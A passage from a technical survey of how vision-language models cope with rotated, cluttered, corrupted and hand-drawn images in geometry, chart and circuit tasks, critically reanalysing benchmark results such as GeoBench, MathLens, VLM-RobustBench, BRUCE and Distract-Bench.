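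Many of DynaMath's changes alter the correct answer, whereas a blur or a slight tilt usually preserves it. A robust model's answer should change when the correct answer does and otherwise stay the same. Researchers call the second property invariance. A model that ignores the figure completely is perfectly invariant, so testing invariance alone cannot show that a model uses the figure.

### Rotating the whole figure

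In *GeoBench*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2025) rotated geometry figures by random angles of up to 20° in either direction and retested four open Qwen models. The benchmark has 1,021 four-option multiple-choice questions at four levels. Level 1 questions ask which numbers or relations the figure shows. Level 2 questions ask which premise is unnecessary, or which intermediate results lead to the goal. Level 3 questions ask which theorem a solution does not use, and Level 4 questions ask where a faulty solution first goes wrong. The table gives the average accuracy of the four models, in per cent.

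| Level | Task | Original | Rotated | No image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading numbers | 78.4 | 75.3 | 43.0 |
| 1 | Reading relations | 26.9 | 29.4 | 21.3 |
| 2 | Finding the unnecessary premise | 32.1 | 30.3 | 31.0 |
| 2 | Finding intermediate results | 53.6 | 51.5 | 52.6 |
| 3 | Finding the unused theorem | 36.3 | 36.4 | 31.7 |
| 4 | Finding the first error | 22.8 | 22.5 | 22.5 |

The scores, which Feng and colleagues call "remarkably consistent", are weak evidence about the effect of rotation for most of these questions, because the models did about as well without any image. At Level 2, removing the image changed no model's score by more than 4 points. The text of the questions above Level 1 already contains the facts in the figure. DeepSeek-R1, which cannot process images, scored 82% on intermediate results, more than any of the four Qwen models. In every condition at Level 4,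 the Qwen models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing.

In the Level 3 comparison, the original and rotated scores seem to come from different sets of questions. The original scores are exact fractions of 97, while the rotated scores are fractions of 171, the full number of questions. The results for reading relations are also not very informative, since only one of the four models was clearly better than guessing on the original figures. That model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, went from 40.7% to 40.0%.

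This leaves number reading as the main real test. The three models that read numbers well started at 86% to 88% and lost 1.8, 5.4 and 8.3 points, while the weakest model gained 3 points from a base of 54%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost the most, falling from 147 to 133 correct answers out of 168. The p-value for this loss is between 0.0001 and 0.08, depending on how many answers changed in each direction. The image contributed 48 points to this model's clean accuracy, so rotation removed about a sixth of that. A small rotation therefore seems to lower accuracy modestly when a model has to read the figure.

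Rotating an image may lower accuracy because it also tilts the letters and digits. MathLens isolates the effect of the shapes by rotating them and keeping the labels upright. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 62.9% for o3 and fell from 33.2% to 31.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. With 926 problems, changes this small could easily be chance. The orientation of the shapes therefore seems to matter very little in ordinary geometry problems.

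### Extra lines and redrawn figures

Each MathLens problem starts as a list of facts in a formal language, from which a program draws the figure. The program turns every fact into an equation. For example, suppose that A lies p units to the right of B and q units above it, and C lies r units to the right of B and s units above it. If AB is perpendicular to BC, then

pr + qs = 0.

The program searches for positions that fit all the equations at once. Every problem has eight versions of its figure: the original textbook diagram, a redrawn base version and six modifications. Two of the researchers checked the material by hand and kept 56% of the candidate problems. The table shows percentage accuracy on the base version and its modifications, with o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 in reasoning mode.

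| Figure | o3 | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 61.4 | 64.4 | 39.1 | 33.2 |
| Rotated | 62.9 | 67.0 | 40.8 | 31.4 |
| Mirrored | 61.7 | 65.6 | 40.7 | 30.6 |
| Points renamed | 57.8 | 61.0 | 39.0 | 29.4 |
| Merged with another figure | 55.8 | 51.5 | 33.6 | 26.9 |
| One to three lines added | 51.9 | 51.0 | 35.2 | 26.1 |
| One to three shapes added | 49.9 | 55.0 | 32.9 | 28.1 |

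Clutter did far more harm than rotation. The lines added in MathLens lowered o3's score by about 10 points and Claude's by 13, although the correct answers stayed the same. This matters for Burger and colleagues' logic diagrams, where a stray line could be mistaken for a wire. The MathLens result suggests that the strokes added to those diagrams could have hurt the models even when the correct answer didn't change. The comparison is loose because the MathLens lines join existing points, while Burger and colleagues' strokes were random.

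Redrawing alone also lowered o3's accuracy, from 66.8% on the textbook diagrams to 61.4% on the base versions. Chung and colleagues suspect that models benefit from familiar diagram styles. Another possible reason is that the redrawn figures need not be to scale. One of them shows an obtuse angle as acute, so a model that estimates angles from the image would do worse on it.

To find out why a model fails on a figure, the researchers used the same list of facts to write a full description in words and a set of short questions, or probes, about seven per problem. A model that fails with the figure can then fall into one of four groups:

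| Probes about the figure | Problem in words only | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| fails | solves | perception |
| passes | fails | reasoning |
| fails | fails | perception and reasoning |
| passes | solves | remainder |

The remainder contains cases in which a model can read the facts and can solve the problem, but fails to do both together. Because it is a leftover category, it may also contain other kinds of errors. The probes offer only two options, so a lucky guess can move a perception error into the remainder. Even so, both Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 did better when the problems were written in words than when they used the base figures. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 84.1% in words and 64.4% with the figures, and o3 solved 74.5% and 61.4%. As models got better at perception and reasoning, a growing share of their errors fell into the remainder.

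Chung and colleagues also compared models that developers had trained further in different ways. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on worked solutions, with or without images. Reinforcement learning lets the model attempt problems and rewards correct final answers. The researchers measured consistency, the probability that a model gives the same answer to two versions of a problem. The six models below all started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose consistency was 31.0%.

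| Model | Type of fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| VL-Rethinker | none | – | 37.3 |
| ShareVL-R1 | none | – | 41.3 |
| R1-OneVision | images and text | 24.0 | 28.5 |
| Vision-R1 | images and text | 21.1 | 39.4 |
| Revisual-R1 | text | 41.0 | 46.9 |
| OVR | text | 42.9 | 49.9 |

Reinforcement learning raised consistency every time, although R1-OneVision still ended below its starting point. Fine-tuning with images lowered consistency. In the last two models, text-only fine-tuning added 10 to 12 points and reinforcement learning added 6 to 7, although the researchers stress the benefit of reinforcement learning.

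Consistency measures agreement among answers, so a model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 100%. It also tends to rise with accuracy, because correct answers agree with each other. But accuracy cannot fully explain the gain for ShareVL-R1, whose consistency rose by 10 points while its accuracy on the base figures rose by 2.

Fine-tuning with images seems to harm accuracy by making models overfit to familiar diagrams. After this fine-tuning, Vision-R1's accuracy barely changed on the textbook originals (34.7% to 34.3%) but fell from 33.2% to 26.8% on the redrawn ones. However, these public models had different training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the training method.

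### Comparing a shape with its rotated copy

Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) make a stronger-sounding claim about rotation in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, reporting that performance "collapses" on images with little recognisable content. They showed models two pictures and asked whether rotating the first would give the second. Half the pairs were true rotations, so guessing gives 50%. Nine people who tried 60 such pairs of characters made no mistakes. The scores below, in per cent, are for rotations of 10° to 90°.

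| Pictures | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 98.9 | 94.7 |
| Sketches of objects | 95.6 | 90.3 |
| Printed English letters | 74.3 | 89.3 |
| Handwritten English letters | 67.8 | 68.3 |
| Characters from 50 handwritten scripts | 75.6 | 76.9 |

The two models scored only 3 to 4 points lower on sketches than on photographs, so "collapse" is too strong a word for that drop. With quarter and half turns, the gap was 6 to 7 points. The drop on written characters is much larger, but unfamiliar scripts don't seem to be the main reason, since both models did worse on handwritten English than on the 50 scripts, which include rare ones such as Glagolitic. Photographs may be easier because a model can compare the objects in them. If one picture shows a dog and the other a house, the model can answer "no" without considering the rotation.

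Most errors on characters came from models answering "no" too often. On the 50 scripts, Gemini correctly rejected 99% of the false pairs but recognised only 55% of the true ones. The four open Qwen models in the main comparison had this tendency even on photographs, where they scored between 50% and 78% on quarter and half turns. The wording of the question has a large effect on some models. Qwen2.5-VL-32B's accuracy on printed letters rose from 53% to 90% when it chose between two statements instead of answering yes or no, while Gemini's scores barely changed.

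Recognising a rotation is also a different task from reading a rotated picture. On the same pairs of photographs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was 99% accurate when asked whether the pictured object was, for example, a dog, but only 59% accurate on the rotation question. A model may therefore read a tilted geometry figure correctly and still fail to recognise it as a tilted copy. These results do not contradict those from GeoBench.

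In a further experiment, Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned the language part of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on plain descriptions of 3,729 sketches, with no examples of rotation. The model's accuracy at recognising rotated sketches rose from 56% to 91%. The encoder had not changed, so its output must already have contained the information needed. The researchers conclude that familiarity with sketches helped the language model use that information. The training may also have made the model more likely to answer "yes", since nearly all its earlier errors were missed rotations.

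### When position carries the meaning

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning*, divide what a model must extract from a figure into basic parts such as points and lines, relations such as parallelism, and quantities such as lengths and angles. Rotating the figure preserves all the relations and quantities in an ordinary geometry problem. If two lines point in directions α and β, a rotation by θ turns these into α + θ and β + θ, and the angle between the lines is still β − α. A "65°" printed beside the angle moves with it. Only the positions on the page change, from (x, y) to

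x′ = x cos θ − y sin θ, y′ = x sin θ + y cos θ.

Rotating a whole graph by 10° anticlockwise about the origin moves a point at (8, 3) to where (7.4, 4.3) used to be. The correct answer is still (8, 3), because the axes have rotated too. A reader who follows the tilted grid lines will find it, but one who goes straight down and straight across the page will probably answer (7, 4). The displacement is roughly the distance from the centre of rotation times the angle in radians, so the second reader makes the largest errors near the edges. The same applies to a Karnaugh map.

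If the point rotates and the axes stay fixed, the correct answer changes. The answer to a direction question can change even when the whole picture rotates. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations*, asked 21 models which of eight directions an arrow pointed in. Moving or shrinking the arrow preserves the answer, but turning it by 45° changes "up" to "top-right" or "top-left".

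GPT-4o scored 78% when the arrow's position varied, 77% when its orientation varied and 70% when its size varied. Most of the open models scored about 40% when the position varied. Individual scores should be read with some caution, because two unrelated models have identical accuracy figures in all eight columns of the published results. In the seven models for which the researchers compared positions, accuracy on arrows was 1 to 9 points higher near the edges of the image than in the middle. This is surprising, because vision models usually perceive the centre best. In LLaVA, an open model the researchers studied more closely, accuracy also fell as the object shrank until it filled about 1% of the image, then levelled off.

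Fan and colleagues also calculated a robustness score, which is high when a model's accuracy and output vary little. A floor effect can make this score misleading. Phi-3-Vision named only 1.8% of objects correctly when their orientation varied, yet its robustness score was 100%.

Six of the models also had to read coordinates. Their accuracy on single plotted points ranged from 1% to 71%. When asked to list the two to six points along a path in order, none got more than 6% of the paths completely right. On six-point paths, accuracy was highest at the first point and mostly declined after it. Training a model on part of the benchmark improved its coordinate reading, but its path tracing remained poor. Moving a point changes the correct answer in both tasks, so these results measure how well models read positions rather than how well they resist perturbations.

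Drawn lines can make exact positions less important. In *NoReGeo*, Abdullaeva, Vasiliuk and colleagues (2026) placed simple figures on a coordinate grid and showed each one both as labelled points alone and with the connecting lines. The models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. Qwen2.5-VL-7B judged whether three points were collinear with 51% accuracy from the points alone and 100% with the lines. On questions about parallel lines, perpendicular lines and right angles, it improved only from 48% to 63%. It never gave the correct coordinates for a reflected or rotated point in either format, although people were right only 5% of the time with points alone.

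A slight tilt should therefore lower accuracy more on coordinate questions than on angle problems, at least for models that locate points relative to the page. None of these experiments rotated a graph together with its axes, so the size of that difference is unknown. Measuring it would require asking about both coordinates and angles with the same points and the same rotation.

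## Test suites with many kinds of image corruption

Burger and colleagues damaged every Phase 2 image in several ways at once, and the geometry experiments changed only a few things about each figure. Test suites apply dozens of changes separately to the same questions, so researchers can rank the changes by how much harm each one does. However, few of the questions are about diagrams.

### Forty-nine transformations

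In March 2026, Saxena and colleagues applied 49 transformations to the images of two multiple-choice benchmarks. They used three strengths for 42 of them. The other seven, such as turning the picture upside down or inverting its colours, are either on or off, which brings the total to 133 settings. The researchers tested 11 open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. Their main results come from the nine models that answered directly with a letter, and they report the other two, "Thinking" versions of Qwen3-VL, separately.

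Most MMBench questions are about what a picture shows, while MMMU-Pro has university-level questions with ten options each. The nine models averaged 88% on MMBench and 36% on MMMU-Pro. Without the images, they scored 41% and 24%. The visual gain, or clean accuracy minus accuracy without the image, is 46.7 points on MMBench and 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. To adjust for this difference, the researchers divide each drop in accuracy by the visual gain, which gives the relative corruption error.

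Flipping the images vertically lowers the MMBench score by 10.3 points. The images had contributed 46.7 points, so the relative corruption error is 10.3 ÷ 46.7 = 22%. On MMMU-Pro, the same flip lowers the score by only 4.2 points, but the images had contributed only 11.9, so the relative error is 4.2 ÷ 11.9 = 35%. The flip therefore does more harm on MMMU-Pro, the reasoning benchmark, by Saxena and colleagues' own relative measure, although they conclude from the raw drops that spatial changes harm perception far more than reasoning.

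The relative measure is unstable when the visual gain is small. The published MMMU-Pro scores are consistent with 324 questions rather than the stated 532. On that count, seeing the image gave Qwen3-VL-4B a net gain of only 23 correct answers. Strong elastic distortion reduced its correct answers by 24, for a relative corruption error of 104%. The researchers call such a change "truly adversarial" because the model does worse than with no image, but here the difference is only one question.

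### Which changes did the most harm

The table gives the average drop on MMBench, in percentage points, for the three Qwen3-VL models and the three InternVL3.5 models that answered directly.

| Change | Qwen3-VL: mild | medium | strong | InternVL3.5: mild | medium | strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upsampling (enlarging) | 2.3 | 13.1 | 28.7 | 3.8 | 17.6 | 30.6 |
| Elastic distortion | 0.8 | 6.0 | 25.3 | 0.8 | 7.9 | 26.3 |
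| Zoom blur | 0.6 | 4.7 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 7.2 | 13.4 |
| Glass blur | 7.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 | 9.8 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| Solarising (inverting bright pixels) | 5.5 | 5.0 | 9.0 | 6.9 | 6.7 | 12.9 |
| Shot noise (grain, as in poor light) | 0.6 | 2.2 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 12.4 |
| JPEG compression | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Across all nine models, the largest drop was 34 points for upsampling and 29 for elastic distortion. The upsampling result is puzzling because enlarging a picture removes no information. Gemma 3 resizes every picture to 896 × 896 pixels by default, so a larger copy should look almost the same to it, yet it lost 32 points. Saxena and colleagues attribute the drop to interpolation artefacts, the traces left when a program fills in pixels between the original ones. But shrinking the image to 15% of its size, which destroys detail, lowered the scores of the four model families by only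 5 to 10 points. Perhaps the program enlarged the picture sixfold in each dimension and then cropped it to its original size. Only about 3% of the picture's area would then remain, and the models would have failed because the answer was no longer in the image.

This matters for the paper's main conclusion, that VLMs are "semantically strong but spatially fragile". On MMBench, a setting lowered a model's score by more than 10 points in 58 cases, and 38 of them involved moving or resampling shapes. Upsampling accounts for 18 of the 38. Without it, the spatial share would fall from 66% to 50%. That is still high given that the remaining spatial settings are a small minority of the 133, but strong elastic distortion and zoom blur account for most of the remaining spatial cases.

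Some of the other large drops may be partly due to models reading the changed picture correctly but being marked wrong, because the researchers kept the stored answers fixed. A horizontal flip changes the correct answer to a question about which object is on the left, and inverting the colours changes the answer to a question about colour. Inversion lowered scores by 10.1 points on MMBench but only 1.4 on MMMU-Pro. Changes that alter the correct answer are not perturbations as defined here, and a person who read the changed picture correctly would also be marked wrong.

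### Mild and strong damage

Mild glass blur lowered MMBench scores by 8.1 points on average, while reducing brightness to a tenth lowered them by only 1.6. Saxena and colleagues call this a "severity paradox", because the darkened picture looks much worse to a person. In a later version of their study, for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, they extended the test to 15 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, and again reported a loss of about 8 points from mild glass blur.

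The paradox seems to come mainly from the severity labels. Darkening squeezes the brightness values together but keeps their order, so multiplying them by ten recovers most of the picture. Glass blur shuffles neighbouring pixels, which no such simple operation can undo. It also did less harm at its strong setting than at its mild one. In the published settings, only the width of the blur changes between levels. A wider blur may smooth over the shuffled pixels and hide part of the damage, which would make the "strong" version easier for a model.

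More generally, the drop did not grow steadily with severity in 30% of the cases on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro. The researchers attribute this to real model behaviour rather than sampling variance because they fixed all the random seeds. But fixing the seeds only ensures that a repeat of the experiment uses the same specks and distortions. Many settings on MMMU-Pro differ by only a question or two, and another seed could reverse their order.

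### Consequences for diagrams

Most mild changes did almost no harm on MMBench, where scores fell by no more than one point in 304 of the 378 combinations of a model and a mild change. A rotation of 5° is not among the five most harmful mild changes for any of the nine models, so it lowered each model's score by at most 2.8 points. Mild elastic distortion lowered the scores of the Qwen and InternVL models by 0.8 points on average. These results agree with the small effect of rotation in GeoBench and MathLens. The "spatial" category is too broad for predicting harm, since it includes both a 5° tilt and a distortion that lowers scores by 25 points.

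The sizes of these drops are not reliable estimates for circuits or Karnaugh maps. In a multiple-choice question about a photograph, a rough impression is often enough to rule out three of the four options. To derive a logic formula, a model has to read every gate and connection correctly, so small errors add up. In MMBench's category for structured pictures such as charts, the average loss over all settings was 4.8 points, compared with about 2.5 for the whole benchmark.

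The same change can also affect black lines on white paper differently from a photograph. Solarising inverts every pixel above a brightness threshold. This gives the sky in a photograph a strange colour, but in a circuit diagram it turns the white paper black while the wires stay black, so little more than faint outlines remain, even at the mild setting. Inverting all the colours was among the most harmful changes on MMBench, but it doesn't change a circuit's formula and leaves the diagram nearly as easy for a person to read.

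### Mathematics and chemistry questions

A suite from August 2026 uses more scientific figures. Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *BRUCE*, tested seven models on multiple-choice questions from MathVista, a collection of mathematical problems with pictures, and on two chemistry sets. ScienceQA has school-level questions, and MMJEE comes from India's entrance exam for engineering colleges. The researchers applied blur, low contrast, rotation by 5° to 20° and cropping around the centre, each at four levels. They summarise the damage with an index:

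index = ¼ × [(1 − A/A₀) + |E − E₀| + (1 − H/H₀) + F]

A is accuracy, E is calibration error (how far the model's confidence is from its accuracy) and H is the variety of answer letters the model gives. The subscript 0 marks values on clean images. F is a weighted rate of answers that go from right to wrong. If a model doesn't report its confidence, the index is the average of the other three terms. An index of 0 means no damage.

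F counts right answers that become wrong but leaves out wrong answers that become right. A model whose answers fluctuate therefore gets a positive F even if its accuracy stays the same or rises. The MathVista results include such a case. Accuracies are in per cent, and the last column gives the average accuracy after the researchers cropped increasing amounts of the image from one side.

| Model | Clean | Corrupted | Mean index | Cut from one side |
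|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 71.9 | 69.4 | 0.120 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 69.6 | 68.6 | 0.108 | 63.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.2 | 58.2 | 0.149 | 59.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 32.4 | 32.4 | 0.203 | 38.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 32.0 | 34.5 | 0.199 | 11.4 |

The small losses in the first three rows, between 1 and 2.5 points on average, look plausible for blur, low contrast, tilts and central crops. But GPT-4.1 also lost only half a point when whole sides of the image were missing, which suggests that many of the questions need little of the picture. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) points out that when a model can answer a question without looking closely, its answer may stay stable under degradation and hide a lack of robustness. Testing the models without images would show how many such questions there are.

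Other results probably reflect faults in the test. Gemini 3.5 Flash is a recent model, yet it scored less than half as much on clean MathVista as the small InternVL2.5-8B. The other models' scores fit a test of 540 MathVista questions and 94 ScienceQA questions. Gemini's round scores of 32.00% on MathVista and 58.00% on ScienceQA are impossible with those question counts, so it probably answered a smaller sample. Rehman and Shafique attribute its poor chemistry results to limited competence in chemistry, but that would not explain its low MathVista score.

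LLaVA-NeXT's average accuracy on corrupted images equals its clean accuracy to two decimal places on both MathVista and ScienceQA. Its mean index also equals its maximum index on both, so every type of corruption produced the same value. If the model's answers never changed, every term of the index should be zero, but the average is 0.203. Perhaps the program reduced all the replies to one default letter or sent the same image each time. Either error would explain the constant accuracy but not the nonzero index.

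Claude Opus 4.7 answered none of the 46 clean MMJEE questions correctly. The other six models averaged 15%, and a model with that success rate would miss all 46 less than once in a thousand tries. Claude's accuracy rose to 13.6% when parts of the images were cut away. It also did better on cut images (68.7%) than on complete ones (58.5%) on ScienceQA. The index is undefined for Claude on MMJEE because its first term divides by a clean accuracy of zero, yet the published value is 0.298.

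Rehman and Shafique write that it would be incorrect to read the zero as an implementation error, because it recurred in repeated runs with the same prompts and parsing, Claude did better on ScienceQA, and other researchers have found failures of Claude models on particular benchmarks. But a faulty parser would also fail in every run. The limit on reply length could be another cause. The researchers fixed this limit to keep truncation from affecting the results, but a model that writes out its reasoning first may reach it before giving a letter. This could affect one dataset more than another, because harder questions lead to longer reasoning. Counting the replies that contain no valid letter, and rerunning those with a higher limit, would show whether the zero is an error. Until then, it can't be used as evidence about chemistry or robustness.

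The researchers also have a second index for images cut from one side, which they say can detect instability before the answer changes. In their example, the index rises from 0 to 0.15 while the model still answers correctly. But the share of the image removed has a weight of one fifth in this index, so cutting away 60% adds 0.12 regardless of how the model responds.

### Distraction without degradation

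A distraction adds something that looks relevant but, unlike blur or noise, leaves the information that matters fully visible. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Distract-Bench to test this, using 506 problems from MathVista, MathVision (a set of competition problems with figures) and the general benchmark MMMU. Each picture contains an added detail that is true but doesn't affect the answer.

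The researchers had people design 100 examples. GPT-5.5 then wrote editing instructions based on these examples, and an image generator carried them out. People checked every picture and discarded the unsuitable ones. In one problem about a regular hexagon, the edit marks a 30° angle that is unrelated to the angle to be found. Two of the tested models answered 30°.

| Model | Clean | With distraction | Drop |
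|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.0 | 73.7 | 6.3 |
| Five reasoning models built on it | 71.9 to 83.4 | 61.3 to 75.3 | 8.1 to 12.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.8 | 83.6 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 85.0 | 81.0 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o | 76.7 | 69.2 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 3.6 |

In both Qwen families, distractions reduced accuracy more in models with extra reasoning training than in the models they came from. Sun and colleagues also applied 20 corruptions to the original versions of the same 506 problems. With these corruptions, the reasoning models kept 1.3 percentage points more of their accuracy than the base models on average, but with distractions they kept 5.0 points less. Of the problems that corruptions caused a base model or its reasoning version to fail, both models failed 38%, compared with 25% for distractions. Distraction therefore seems to be a separate weakness, and a good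 score on blurred images doesn't guarantee that a model will handle distractions well.

The replies offer some evidence of how the added detail affects GPT-5, which mentioned it in 9% of its correct answers and 53% of its wrong ones. About 57 wrong answers mentioned the detail, but the total number of wrong answers rose by only 18, so many of the 57 were probably answers to problems that GPT-5 would have failed anyway, and on which it was searching for anything useful.

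The drops may be larger than those from accidental clutter, since GPT-5.5 was instructed to favour details that lead to a specific wrong answer. The image generator may also slightly alter other parts of a picture. Comparing against edits that add no misleading detail would control for these changes. A stray line on a circuit diagram is between distraction and degradation. It hides little, but unlike the additions in Distract-Bench, it can be false evidence about the circuit.

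Sun and colleagues also applied the 20 corruptions, which include a completely blank image, to the commonly used smaller test versions of MathVista (1,000 problems) and MathVision (304 problems). Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell from 77.0% to 67.6% on MathVista but only from 63.5% to 61.8% on MathVision when it was asked to reason step by step. Accuracy also fell more on MathVista for most of the other models. One of them, MM-Eureka, improved on MathVision from 29.6% to 31.3%, a gain of five problems.

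### When damage raises the score

Losses are the normal result. *CLEAR* (2026) reports substantial drops on degraded versions of six standard benchmarks, for GPT-4o as well as open models of various sizes. But nearly every large suite also contains some gains, and Xing, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models*, made these their subject. They argue that some models do better on images that look worse to people. Their MathVista scores, in per cent, are:

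| Image | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.6-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 23.3 | 26.5 | 61.6 |
| Gaussian noise | 24.2 | 29.8 | 57.5 |
| Motion blur | 24.4 | 25.2 | 56.6 |
| Defocus blur | 24.4 | 25.7 | 56.5 |
| Snow | 24.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 |
| Fog | 24.8 | 30.7 | 61.6 |

Only the two weak models gained accuracy. The third model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which solves most of the problems on clean images, lost 4 to 9 points in four conditions. On TextVQA, which requires reading text in photographs, all three models lost accuracy under every type of damage.

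LLaVA-1.5's five gains are all measured against the same clean score, so they aren't independent evidence. MathVista has 1,000 problems here, and the gains are between 8 and 15 problems. If chance lowered the clean score by about a dozen problems, most of the gains would disappear. LLaVA-1.6's gain of 42 problems in fog is harder to dismiss. It would be statistically significant unless about 460 or more answers changed from right to wrong or wrong to right. But it is the largest of the ten LLaVA comparisons in the table, and some of the fog results are suspect. Phi-3-Vision and Phi-3.5-Vision each have the same scores in fog as on clean images in all 13 MathVista columns and all seven MMMU columns, as if the program had never applied the fog.

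The paper's second claim, that repairing damaged images often doesn't help, has similar problems. After one type of repair, LLaVA-1.5 scored exactly 31.0% on MMMU for all five kinds of damage. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 0.00% on ScienceQA's image questions after every repair. Like Claude's zero in BRUCE, these scores suggest a fault in the pipeline.

The Phi-3-Vision results also show why an overall average can mislead. Motion blur cut the model's score on questions about charts and other figures from 57.6% to 27.9%, while its score on geometry problems rose from 41.8% to 43.8%, a gain of about four problems. Blur destroys the small numbers on a chart's axes. Geometry figures contain few such numbers, and the question text often repeats them, so the geometry score doesn't show that the model could still read the blurred figures.

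VLM-RobustBench has a similar result. Qwen3-VL-4B has an average relative corruption error of −6.8% on MMMU-Pro, and 99 of the 133 settings raised its score. This is weak evidence that damage helps. The model's visual gain is only 7.1 points, and 6.8% of that is about half a point, or one to two of the 324 questions. All 133 comparisons again share one clean score, so two more correct answers on the clean images would have turned the average improvement into a loss.

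### Four explanations

At least four things could make a model's score rise when its images get worse. Each would raise scores on a different set of questions, so experiments could distinguish the causes.

| Explanation | Where gains should appear | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | On different questions in each repeat | Repeat the clean runs and use several random versions of each change |
| Guessing from the text | On questions the model answers correctly without the image | Run every question without its image |
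| Less distracting detail | Where irrelevant detail competes with the relevant part | Blur or erase only the irrelevant part |
| Closer match to the training data | On images in a style that the model rarely saw in training | Redraw the clean images in several styles, or retrain the model with damaged images |

Chance is the best-supported explanation so far for the gains in accuracy. In VLM-RobustBench, an average mild change turned 2.2% of the MMMU-Pro answers from right to wrong and 1.7% from wrong to right. With about seven questions lost and six gained, a net gain in some settings is almost inevitable. Saxena and colleagues warn that gains below half a point may be noise. Chance alone could also explain MM-Eureka's five problems and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rise on the Karnaugh maps.

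Guessing from the text explains why a score doesn't fall better than it explains why one rises. Even Qwen3-VL-4B does better with the images than without them, so ignoring them more often should lower its average. Its score could rise only if it fell back on the text mainly for questions where it had misread the picture. Still, low reliance on the image seems to matter. When asked to reason step by step, the same model lost 1.3 points on average on MMMU-Pro instead of gaining half a point. Its Thinking version, which scores 12 points higher on clean images, lost 2.5.

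Xing and colleagues favour the idea that damage removes distracting detail. They measured which parts of the image LLaVA-1.5 used for its answers on ScienceQA, and found that its attention generally became more concentrated as the damage increased. However, its average accuracy on the benchmark's image questions fell slightly, from 64.9% to 64.6%. More concentrated attention evidently does not produce better answers by itself, and it may be on the wrong part of the image. Distract-Bench would allow a more direct test. If blurring only the added detail restored the lost accuracy, but blurring an equally large neutral area did not, that would show that removing distractions causes gains.

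Some models improved after moderate cropping and declined after heavier cropping, and Rehman and Shafique give the same explanation for this. But cropping can also enlarge what remains. Their pipeline resizes every image for InternVL2.5-8B to 448 × 448 pixels, so removing the outer fifth of the width and height makes the rest 25% larger and small labels easier to read. Covering the same area with white would remove the detail without enlarging the rest.

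The least tested explanation is that some perturbations make diagrams more like the training data. A model trained mostly on compressed web images might do better on a slightly blurred diagram than on a sharp one because the blurred diagram is more like those images. If so, the gain should recur on new diagrams in the same style and differ between models with different training data. None of these suites compares models that differ only in their training data.

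As a simple control for all four, researchers could shift each clean image by one pixel, which no person would notice, and rerun the questions. If the score changes as much as it did under blur or fog, the gain under those corruptions needs no separate explanation.

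## Hand-drawn circuits, noisy schematics and photographed homework

A photographed worksheet may be blurred, tilted and shadowed at once, with a half-finished pencil solution across the figure. Tests on such photographs include realistic mixtures of defects, and some defects that the usual recipes leave out, such as glare, bent paper and print showing through from the other side. But researchers can't tell from a failure which defect caused it, as with Burger and colleagues' combined recipes, and they often have no clean copy of the page for comparison.

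### Sixty-six circuits drawn by hand

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model-Based Systems for End-to-End Circuit Analysis Problem Solving*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 66 undergraduate circuit problems, whose answers are usually voltages or currents rather than logic formulas. Each problem came with its printed textbook diagram and four hand-drawn versions: on white paper, on lined paper, in a digital notebook, and on white paper with international (IEC) symbols instead of the textbook's American ones.

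The researchers first gave Gemini each problem directly. They then tested a pipeline in which Gemini starts by describing the circuit in words. Separate software crops each voltage and current source into a small image, which Gemini uses to check which way the source points. Gemini then solves the problem from the corrected description and writes an input file for ngspice, a circuit simulator. If Gemini's answer differs from the simulator's, the pipeline produces both again. If they still differ, a person corrects the description and, where necessary, comments on the solution. The table gives the percentage correct at each stage.

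| Diagram | Gemini alone | Circuit description | Pipeline, first try | Pipeline with retries and human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed | 69.7 | 97.0 | 81.8 | 97.0 |
| White paper | 71.2 | 84.8 | 75.8 | 90.9 |
| Lined paper | 62.1 | 80.3 | 75.8 | 89.4 |
| Digital notebook | 60.6 | 87.9 | 78.8 | 90.9 |
| IEC symbols | 68.2 | 86.4 | 77.3 | 92.4 |

Hand drawing made little difference to Gemini on its own. It averaged 65.5% on the four hand-drawn versions, about 4 points less than on the printed diagrams, and did slightly better on white paper than on print. The largest loss was six problems, on the digital notebook version. That loss would be statistically significant only if Gemini solved no problems in the notebook version that it had missed in print. In an earlier test on the same printed diagrams, possibly with slightly different prompts, Gemini solved 51 of the 66 problems rather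 than 46. This five-problem difference on unchanged images is almost as large as the notebook loss.

The effect on the circuit descriptions is clearer. Gemini described 97% of the printed diagrams without mistakes, but only 85% of the hand-drawn ones. Its first-try accuracy on the problems fell less, from 82% to 77%, partly because some misreadings don't affect the answer. In one problem, Gemini misread the connections but still found the solution because the question text said which parts were in series.

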